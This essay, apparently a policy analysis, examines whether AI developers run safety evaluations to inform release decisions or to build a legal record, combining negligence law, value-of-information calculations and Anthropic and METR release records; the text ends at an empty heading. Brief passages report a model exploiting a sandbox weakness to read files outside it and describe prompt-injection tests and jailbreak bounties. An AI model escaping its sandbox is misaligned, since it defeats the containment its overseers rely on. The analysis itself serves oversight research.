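# AI evaluations run to document diligence rather than to inform decisions

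## How AI models are tested before release, and how courts judge care

Companies that build large AI models run evaluations before releasing them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The developer then makes a release decision, choosing to release the model, hold it back, restrict access to it, or add safeguards.

Test results often inform the decision to release a model, but a developer can also pay for a costly test, run it competently and publish the result when no result would have changed the release. This is odd because the same money and staff time could have gone into a test that might have changed something. One explanation is that if the model later hurts someone, a court may have to judge how careful the developer was, and an extensive record of tests would be useful then. The test may also simply be a bad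 one, or the engineers may want the result for some other purpose, and it is hard to tell these cases apart from outside.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. One test measured how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A variant without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test's targets were simulated people and because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score so high on it that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic went ahead with the release. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported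 a score on the influence test slightly below that of Mythos 5.1. If a score in that range did not delay the September release, it is hard to think of a score that would have done so on its own.

### Kinds of evaluation

Automated question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The developer sends the model a fixed list of prompts, and a program, often another AI model, marks the answers. Anthropic's standard set includes plainly harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which it should answer. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused the harmless ones, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Once a set is written, running it on the next model takes little more than computing time, so a developer can easily keep using it after it has stopped being informative.

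In agent tasks, the model gets tools, a computer environment and a goal that takes many steps, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Other agent tests measure how the model behaves under attack. In a prompt injection test, for instance, the tester hides instructions in a web page or file and checks whether the model obeys them. Agent tests take more work because someone has to build each environment and make sure the model can't get out of it. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

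In red-teaming, people attack a model's safeguards the way a malicious user would. Some are specialists on staff, and others are members of the public whom the developer pays for each success, an arrangement software companies call a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company ran bounties between April 20 and September 11, 2026, against its biological weapons classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic compared the results with those of its own automated attacker. It wanted that system to find jailbreaks, meaning ways round the safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined, and in October it declared that goal met.

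An uplift trial is an experiment comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Researchers recruit volunteers, give the model to one group and only ordinary resources to the other, and have experts grade the work of both. This is slow because it needs people, supervision and a safe stand-in for the dangerous task, but it comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, CB-1, concerns whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A question set can show that the model has the relevant facts, but a trial with human subjects tests far more directly whether a beginner can use them.

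Developers can run any of these tests themselves or have outsiders run them. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. OpenAI divides its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and trials in which subject experts use the model on real tasks from their field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead distinguishes outsiders who bring their own methods and may reach a different conclusion about safety than the developer from those who mainly provide expertise or staff the developer lacks.

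Outsiders' access varies considerably, and the arrangements changed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had pledged.

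### One model from test to release

The process for Fable 5.1 starts with a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined levels of capability, attached required safeguards to each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version is looser. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Its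 recommendations for the industry call on developers to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, whatever tests that argument uses.

Anthropic had already dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, saying that such tests may miss new risks or raise concern too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. Those are fair points, and being free to change tests also lets a company retire useless ones. But readers can no longer look up a published score in the policy to find out what the company should have done.

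The policy's changelog contains another admission from 2024. Anthropic had been repeating its full round of assessments every three months, which it found "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It decided to repeat them instead after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. This is first-hand evidence that routine testing can crowd out better testing, but it isn't evidence about fear of lawsuits, because Anthropic had set the schedule itself.

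Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and runs most of its published evaluations on the final ones. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to see what the model is capable of. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model had passed the CB-1 threshold but not the next one, CB-2, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

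Several of these findings match choices the company made in the release. It kept the biological safeguards from the previous model, Fable 5. The new model was better at hacking, so the company set its cyber classifiers to a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless work. It also released the model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. The split dates from June, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explained it by the model's powerful capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer pair in November with the same arrangement. A release decision is therefore rarely a plain yes or no, and a test that could never have stopped a launch may still have shaped its terms.

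Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, approves the relevant deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. Outside testers do not have a vote, but the company states that their input contributes to its launch decisions.

The company publishes a system card alongside the model to report its evaluations. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. About forty of those pages give scores in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work, which are at least as much product information as safety evidence. The length of a system card is therefore a poor measure of how much safety testing was done.

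The last document is the risk report, which argues how much risk a developer's models pose, taking both tests and safeguards into account. Anthropic publishes system cards with each release and risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026, the argument about misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report uses test results to support individual claims, alongside evidence from monitoring and from experience with earlier models.

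Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

Fable 5.1 came out between two of these reports, so its system card updates the one from August. The most notable change in the August report was that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in June. It attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations, and still went ahead with the release of Fable 5.1.

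### Negligence, strict liability and discovery

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot, a user asks it how to deep-clean a bathroom, and it recommends mixing two products that together give off chlorine gas. The user ends up in hospital and sues the developer.

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) sets out what the user would have to prove in a negligence case under American law, which varies somewhat from state to state. The developer must have owed the user a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that failure must have caused a real injury. The user must show that each point is more likely true than not. The standard of care is what a reasonably prudent developer would have done, which a jury ordinarily decides. In the bathroom case, the jury might consider whether such a developer would have tested its chatbot on household chemicals before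 launch, and a record of that testing would help the defence.

Choi explains that following industry practice is no excuse if the whole industry is too lax, and that complying with a recognised standard is persuasive evidence of care but not automatic proof. Nobody expects a reasonable developer to have adopted cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Courts compare doctors and lawyers with the actual customs of their field, and Choi thinks this standard might suit AI better while practices are still changing fast. If courts treated AI developers that way, each developer would have an obvious reason to run whatever tests its competitors run.

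The causation requirement complicates the legal explanation for pointless tests. The user must show that the injury would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. If a test could not have changed anything the developer did, skipping it cannot have caused the injury, so on a strict reading of the rule the developer risks nothing by leaving it out. Any legal value such a test has most likely comes from the general impression of care it makes on a jury, a judge or an opponent weighing a settlement.

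Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm regardless of the care taken. Under this rule, the hospitalised user would need to show that the chatbot's advice caused the injury, and the developer would then have to pay however thoroughly it had tested the chatbot. In Choi's account, the rule is attractive because a company that knows best how to prevent harm must either use that knowledge or pay for the harm. If AI developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalises them. Choi also observes that American courts have retreated from strict liability in practice. Even product liability, which began as a strict regime, now depends mostly on what was reasonable. A developer's record of care can therefore matter even in cases nominally governed by strict liability.

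During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant internal documents, the injured user's lawyers could demand the chatbot's test results and the staff messages about them. If they found that a tester had reported the chlorine answer three weeks before launch and nobody had fixed it, the developer's own testing would be the best evidence against it. A company that tests to document its diligence therefore risks producing evidence that it was careless.

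### What makes an evaluation defensive

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a scan they expect to learn nothing from, because skipping it would look bad if the patient sued. By analogy, a defensive evaluation is one that a developer runs mainly to show the result later to a court, a regulator or a critic.

This definition is about motive. A test is decision-relevant if at least one plausible result would change what someone does, regardless of why the test was run. (Decision theorists quantify this as the value of information.) A developer may order a test purely for its lawyers and then delay the launch because the result is so alarming. A team that sincerely wants to know something may also run a test that could never have answered its question.

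Anthropic's influence test could well belong to that second group. Its faults, saturation and simulated targets, are a reason to doubt that the test was useful for the release, but they aren't evidence about why Anthropic ran it. A well-meaning developer can also end up with a faulty test, especially when models improve faster than anyone can write new tests.

Some tests inform decisions other than whether to release a model. In June, Anthropic found that its new models had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by adding a safeguard, a change to the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website. It also set out to correct the behaviour when training future models, which is a decision about different products. Incidents during testing can also matter outside the company. When Anthropic reviewed unintended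 actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use, it found cases involving the websites of American government agencies, including federal ones. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. Even the saturated influence test might be useful for other decisions, since running it on successive models shows roughly how they compare.

A developer can also have several motives for a single test. Anthropic brings in outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company also states that the evaluators' findings contribute to launch decisions, and it gives public accountability as a reason for working with independent evaluators. One round of outside testing can serve all of these purposes, and would probably also look good in court. Whether a test counts as a defensive evaluation therefore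 depends heavily on the word "mainly" in the definition. A rough way to apply that word is to ask whether the developer would still pay for the test if nobody outside the company could ever learn about it.

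## When a test result can change a decision

How much a test's result would improve a developer's own choices determines whether the developer would pay for it if nobody outside the company could ever see it. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate this improvement. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) judge an experiment by the decision that follows it. They worked out the method for business problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts that may be defective, or whether a clinic should switch to a new drug.

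### Putting a number on a result

The calculation starts from the action the decision maker would take on present beliefs. A result that leaves that action in place is worth nothing. A result that leads to a different action is worth the difference between how the two actions should turn out, given the updated beliefs. The value of the whole test is the average over its possible results, with each one weighted by its probability. In terms of losses:

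$$\text{value of information} = \min_a \mathrm{E}[L(a,\theta)] - \mathrm{E}_z\big[\min_a \mathrm{E}[L(a,\theta)\mid z]\big]$$

Here *a* is the action, *θ* is the true state of the world, *z* is the test result and *L* is the loss. The first term is the expected loss from acting now, and the second is the expected loss from acting after seeing the result.

Suppose a developer must choose between two levels of safeguards for a new model. Standard safeguards lead to a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Strong safeguards lead to a loss of 8 either way, because they block some harmless work and take money to run. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Without a test, strong safeguards are the best choice, because their loss of 8 is lower than the expected loss of 20 from standard safeguards.

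Now suppose the developer can run a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. The test would flag 18 of the dangerous ones and 16 of the safe ones, and the developer would use strong safeguards on those 34, for a loss of 272. It would clear the other 66, which would get standard safeguards. Two of those would be dangerous, for a loss of 200. The total loss is 472, or 4.72 per model, compared with 8 without the test, so the test is worth 3.28 per model.

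A weaker test catches only 60% of dangerous models and still clears 80% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, it clears 72, of which 8 are dangerous. Giving those 72 standard safeguards would cost 800, while strong safeguards would cost 576. The developer therefore uses strong safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value. With the same rate of false alarms, a test must catch more than about 72% of dangerous models to have any value.

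The 60% test is informative in the ordinary sense. When it clears a model, the chance of danger falls from 20% to 11%, and when it flags one, the chance rises to 43%. But strong safeguards are the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 8%, so neither result changes the decision. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, drew this distinction in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so news of losing all one's money in the stock market and news of having whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if the two events are equally likely. Howard argued that a decision maker must also consider the consequences.

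The same calculation gives the most that any test of this model's danger could be worth for this decision. A perfect test would lead to strong safeguards for the 20 dangerous models and standard ones for the rest. The average loss would then be 1.6, which makes a perfect test worth 6.4. If the developer has already run the 90% test, further testing can add at most 3.12. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this remainder as a cap on further spending.

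Howard's main example concerned a firm bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because the firm could then control whether it won the contract. Similarly, a test of an AI model is worth more when the developer can respond to what it finds, so the thing the developer is most unsure about is not necessarily the thing most worth testing.

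Howard also found that knowing both the costs and the rival bid was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. This makes it harder to claim that a particular test was pointless. Suppose the developer runs two different 60% tests whose errors are independent. If the model passes both, the chance of danger falls to about 6%, low enough for standard safeguards. The pair is worth about 1.15 even though each test alone is worth nothing. But independence is a strong assumption. If two question sets miss the same dangerous models, the second adds nothing, and question sets written by the same team may well have the same gaps.

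### How the value falls to zero

If the developer has already settled on strong safeguards, its loss is 8 with or without the test. That policy can be sensible, and in the example it is the right choice when no good test is available, but also paying for the test does not improve this decision. Similarly, if management will not move a launch date, a test meant to inform the launch cannot change whether it goes ahead on that date.

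A developer's beliefs can be firm enough to settle the outcome even when it hasn't announced a decision. If it thought the chance of danger was only 1%, a flag from the 90% test would raise that to just over 4%, and it would stay with standard safeguards. If it thought the chance was 60%, a clean result would still leave it above 8%. The 90% test has value only when the developer's estimate before testing is between about 2% and 41%, so it can be useful for some models but not others.

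A test is also worth less when everyone can predict its result. Suppose a test flags every dangerous model but has become so easy that it also flags 98% of safe ones. It then clears fewer than two models in a hundred. Each clean result is completely reliable and saves the developer 8, but clean results are so rare that the test is worth only about 0.13. Saturation has roughly this effect on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's influence test may have been weak as well as saturated, because its targets were simulated.

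Some of this waste is avoidable. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compared the usual practice of spreading trials evenly over all scenarios with an adaptive method that chooses each scenario based on earlier results and how much harm a failure would do. The uniform method used 34% of its trials on scenarios that never fail, while the adaptive method used 2.8%. With only 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% for the uniform method. This advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the size of the whole collection. Some trials that look wasted are still needed, because nobody knows in advance exactly which scenarios never fail.

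A result can also come too late. If the developer launches with strong safeguards and learns a month later that the model is safe, the test was worthless for the launch, though it may still have some value if the developer can change the safeguards afterwards. In the example, if the costs build up evenly over a model's life and the result of the 90% test arrives halfway through, the test is worth 1.64 rather than 3.28. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations once they are precise enough, notes that slow testing also leaves less time for fixing problems and for thinking about what to do.

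Finally, a result has no value if nobody can or will act on it. The people who run a test may have no authority over the release. The formula assumes that whoever gets the result takes the best available action, which real organisations do not always do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that safeguards against catastrophe could fail, includes the case in which other priorities override an accurate evaluation. In that case, the calculated value is what the test could have been worth if the company had acted on the result.

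Applying this to a real release requires probabilities and losses that people will disagree about. Outsiders can often avoid most of the disagreement by asking whether the choice would be the same for every plausible estimate, because if it would, a better estimate can't improve it. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies this check to companies deciding which language models should do which jobs. In one calculation, having better information than the available quality estimates was worth roughly $35,000. Similarly, a critic who wants to show that a safety test was useless for a launch has to show that the developer would have done the same thing after any result it could reasonably have expected.

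### Evaluation and repair

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies this reasoning to a product already in use. In the paper's model, an AI agent's reliability drifts from week to week for reasons the company doesn't fully see. Evaluation gives the company a noisy measurement of that reliability. Repairs can improve it, but they cost money and engineers can do only so many.

Their first proposition is that evaluation has no value unless repairs depend on its results. If the company fixes its repair schedule in advance, or can't make repairs at all, the agent is exactly as reliable with evaluation as without it, and the company has wasted the money it spent on evaluation. A company therefore can't sensibly set its evaluation budget without considering its repair budget.

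Another proposition concerns the company's repair capacity. Zhang and Esposito use a small example to show that more capacity does not always make evaluation more useful. An agent has one of two equally likely faults. The fault will cost the company 10 unless it is repaired, and each repair costs 1. A company that can't make any repairs gains nothing from knowing which fault is real. A company that can make only one repair has an expected gain of 4 if it guesses and 9 if it knows, so the information is worth 5. If it can make two repairs, it can fix both for a net gain of 8, and knowing which fault is real adds only 1.

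Testing matters most to a developer that can take some precautions and has to choose among them. A developer that puts its strongest safeguards on every model has less use for a test of which models need them, and one that can't strengthen its safeguards has no use for the test unless it is willing to delay or restrict the release.

Zhang and Esposito also studied a real agent, which interviews job applicants by video for a recruitment firm called micro1. Between March 26 and August 24, 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist of items such as interruptions, delays and conversation structure. Over about the same period, the firm made only three updates that affected the live agent's behaviour, one in April and two in July.

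Evaluation results were thus arriving much faster than changes to the product. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, although they note that a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would look the same. The results also went out of date. By their estimate, after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed by as much as it did in its largest update. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks. (They also derive a formula for how often to re-test.)

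After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's overall score rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. The share of interviews with a critical failure rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May and then fell to 2.5%. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems on the same support system.

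Zhang and Esposito state that their data do not show how much of this the evaluation programme caused. The firm evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no comparison group. No entry in the firm's log of code changes cites an evaluation finding. About 63% of the logged changes came within a week of a reviewer signing off results, slightly below the roughly 67% expected by chance. Most of the movement in the overall score happened between logged updates to the live agent. The biggest jump came around the start of June, seven weeks after the last logged update.

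The study therefore illustrates the propositions but does not test them. The first proposition is nearly true by definition, so no data could overturn it. The study does show how little a company may be able to say afterwards about whether its testing mattered. Zhang and Esposito say that to find out, the firm would have had to record at the time which finding prompted each change, and deliberately vary the amount of evaluation.

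The firm could decide whether to fund the evaluation programme without knowing exactly how many complaints it prevented. The reviewers' pay totalled $7,806 a month. In September, the firm received 428 fewer interview complaints than it would have if complaints had kept pace with technical problems since May. If handling a complaint costs $100, the programme pays for itself by preventing about 18% of those 428 complaints. At $25 a complaint, it would need to prevent 73%. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time and uses a favourable month, since the average reduction over the summer was much smaller. Still, the engineers could probably judge whether evaluation was responsible for a fifth of the reduction. A safety team would find the same calculation much harder, because it would have to estimate the cost of rare disasters instead of complaints.

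### Benefits beyond the release decision

Tests can also have uses beyond the decision they were meant for, and the formula can often account for these if it covers more decisions. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, but that not every one needs to settle whether a model launches. A test of how well a coding agent handles one kind of bug may just help engineers decide what to fix next. Other tests check for rare, damaging failures, any one of which would be enough to stop a launch.

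A test result can also change a decision made before release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked case in which the decision changes from whether to deploy a system to whether a company called RobotCorp should keep paying for the safety controls and evidence it would need to deploy later. A test run far too early to settle deployment could easily settle whether RobotCorp should keep paying.

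Almost any result might conceivably affect some future choice, so this standard could be too easy to meet. The formula counts a decision only if someone will actually face it and the result has a real chance of changing it. A developer that says a test informs future training should be able to say what it would train differently after a bad score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks for this kind of link between outcomes and actions.

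Trends in test results can also change a decision. Running the same test on each new model can show how fast a dangerous ability is growing, which might help a developer decide when to start building stronger safeguards. The series can be valuable even if no single score changes a decision, but the scores have to be comparable. In the interviewing study, a stricter reviewer joined in May, and the unadjusted scores then showed almost no trend even though the agent was improving. Having a long series also doesn't justify keeping a test that has become saturated.

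The formula is harder to apply to unforeseen findings, because it requires a list of possible results and the most important one may not be on it. The interviewing firm saw this with a test version of its agent. Reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the weeks before a problem began to 3.9 at its worst point, while scores on the technical checklist barely moved. The checklist didn't cover what the reviewers had noticed. The problem never reached the live product, although the records don't show whether the reviewers' scores were the reason. Similarly, during the outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner learned that the model could get out of its sandbox.

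A developer can add "something we haven't thought of" to the list of possible results and guess at its probability, but the same guess could justify almost any test. It is fairer to compare the test with other uses of the same money. Skilled people exploring a new model with few restrictions seem more likely to find something unexpected than a program scoring the same fixed questions for the tenth time. The possibility of surprise is a better argument for open-ended testing than for testing in general.

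When a test contributes to shared science, its value includes its effect on other people's decisions as well as the developer's own. If a developer publishes a careful uplift trial, other companies may change their safeguards and researchers may design better trials, even if the developer itself does nothing. The formula can include these benefits, but most of them go to people who didn't pay for the trial, so a developer that considers only its own interests will run too few. How much others gain also depends on what the developer publishes, and a bare statement that the model passed would help them very little.

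The formula leaves out the benefit of deterrence, even with a longer list of decisions. Suppose staff know every model will face the 90% test, and the extra care they take cuts the chance of a dangerous model from 20% to 1%. The developer can now use standard safeguards at an expected loss of 1 instead of 8. As shown above, at 1% even a flag from the test would not change the developer's choice of safeguards, so by the formula the test is worth nothing. Yet testing has saved 7, minus the cost of the extra care. The formula omits this saving because it treats the chance of danger as fixed, but here the prospect of a test lowered it.

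A long run of uneventful passes doesn't prove that a test is useless, because the test may work as a deterrent. But deterrence only works if a bad result has consequences for somebody, since staff have little reason to fear a failure that they know management will ignore. A developer that defends a test as a deterrent should therefore be able to describe what would happen to the model, or to the people responsible for it, after a bad score.

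The formula captures part of the value of public trust. If hospitals would buy a model after a good result and refuse it after a bad one, their decisions depend on the test, so the formula can count them. But people may also feel reassured because a developer tests a lot, whatever the tests show. That reassurance can be very valuable to the company, as can a test record that helps it in court. Neither benefit comes from anyone learning something that improves a decision. The public also may not gain from trusting a company more because of tests that could hardly have come out differently.

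### What counts as excessive

Raiffa and Schlaifer define the net gain of an experiment as the expected value of its result minus its cost. A test with a negative net gain is excessive in the simplest sense. In the safeguards example, the 90% test is worth running at a cost of 2 but excessive at a cost of 5. If the test were free, the developer should wait for the result. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* include a basic theorem that waiting for the result of a free experiment is strictly better than deciding immediately if the result might change the decision.

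Real tests take money and staff time. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars of computing. Staff time may well matter more, because people running one test can't be designing another. Anthropic, for example, admitted that its three-monthly schedule had crowded out more comprehensive testing. Even a cheap test can therefore be excessive if it takes the place of a much better one.

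Whether a test is worth running has to be judged by what the developer knew beforehand. In the example, the 90% test flags about a third of models, and the developer then uses the strong safeguards it would have used anyway. The test was still worth running in those cases, because it had a 66% chance of changing the developer's choice. Every test in a public record could therefore have been worthwhile, even if many of them changed nothing.

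The value of a test depends heavily on whose costs and benefits are counted. Suppose the developer would bear only a quarter of the harm from a dangerous model, so that it loses 25 instead of 100. Without a test, it now prefers standard safeguards, because they carry an expected loss of 5 for it, while strong safeguards cost 8. The 90% test is worth only 1.78 to this developer. Counting everyone's losses, the test cuts the expected loss from 20 to 4.72, so it is worth 15.28 to society. If the test costs 4, running it is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. If developers escape much of the harm they cause, as seems likely for the worst accidents, they will run too few tests of this kind.

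Society and the developer can also disagree about when to stop testing. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study decision makers who receive an early signal and then choose how much more information to gather. Their example is a treatment that helps severe cases a lot and mild ones a little, but harms patients with a third condition. An early signal can leave the doctor confident enough to order no more tests, even though the tests would have led to better treatment on average. The doctor saves the cost of testing, but patients do worse than they would have without the early signal. This can't happen when there are only two possible states, as in the safeguards example, under the kind of testing costs studied in the paper. Real models can be dangerous in many ways, so a cheap automated test could do harm if a reassuring score led the developer to skip an uplift trial.

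A test can also be worth its cost to the developer but not to society. Suppose the earlier developer that bears the whole loss runs the 60% test at a cost of 2. The result can't affect its choice of safeguards, but the developer expects the record of the test to save it 5 in court, for a net gain of 3. An injured person would otherwise have received that 5, so society gains nothing from the saving and loses the 2 spent on the test.

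## What developers' records show about tests and release decisions

A developer can benefit from a test even if it improves nobody's decisions, but only records of real releases can show how often this happens. Most of the detailed records come from Anthropic, which publishes long system cards and lets outsiders criticise its risk reports in public. Its weak tests are therefore easier to find than those of companies that publish less.

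### Tests that models have outgrown

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved almost every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. On CyberGym, which is based on flaws in real software, it succeeded 66% of the time with a single attempt. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests, so they could no longer track progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so no score would have required a particular safeguard. The company still acted on the result by putting more effort into harder tests and into monitoring for misuse.

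"Saturated" describes Cybench better than it does CyberGym. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, so the test could still distinguish the two models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 at the end of June, it reported four cyber tests in depth, including CyberGym but not Cybench, which looks like a sensible cut.

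Anthropic's tests of research ability mattered more, because its policy at the time attached consequences to the result. A model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company used a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that did badly on them clearly couldn't do that job, but doing well didn't show that it could. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance, so the tasks could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees instead.

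METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) largely critiques an employee survey. On the key question, employees estimated the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero.

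Five of the 16 participants did not choose that box at first. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also thought the survey's framing might have nudged people towards low answers, since a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of those conversations.

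METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. The months of public use could not have informed the launch. METR began its official review in March, about a month after the release, and by the time it sent Anthropic the finished review in late April, Mythos Preview had already overtaken Opus 4.6.

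It is unclear how much a different survey result would have changed. Under the policy, a model that crossed the threshold needed two safeguards. Opus 4.6 already had the first, the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the policy's tiers of protections. The second was a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised a report meeting this second requirement for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on subjective judgements about the threshold. It published the report on February 10, shortly after the launch. A worse survey result might have led Anthropic to finish the report sooner or take stronger measures, but both required safeguards were already in place or promised.

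In the June system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the old research tasks as "no longer critical" for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. It stopped reporting tasks on which all recent models had reached the maximum score, and kept the tasks with open-ended scores and a compiler-writing task that still distinguished between models. For three of the remaining tasks, Anthropic equates a particular score with 40 hours of human work.

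| Task | 40-hour mark | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 300× | 372× | 431× | 285× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.80 |
| Writing a compiler | 90% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 76.1% |

Sonnet 5 missed all three marks, while the two stronger models missed only the compiler mark. Tasks that have become useless for judging the strongest models can still help measure a weaker one.

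For Mythos 5, the strongest model it had released by then, Anthropic relied on the broader judgements that it had not seen AI double the pace of its progress for a sustained period and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. These judgements address the real question more directly than a forecasting exercise does, but they are harder to check. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

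In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

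Anthropic had meanwhile reworded the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects the leading companies to change a threshold, or avoid applying it, if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. If he is right, a model's score and the published threshold are not enough to predict what the company will do.

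### Safeguards adopted before the answer

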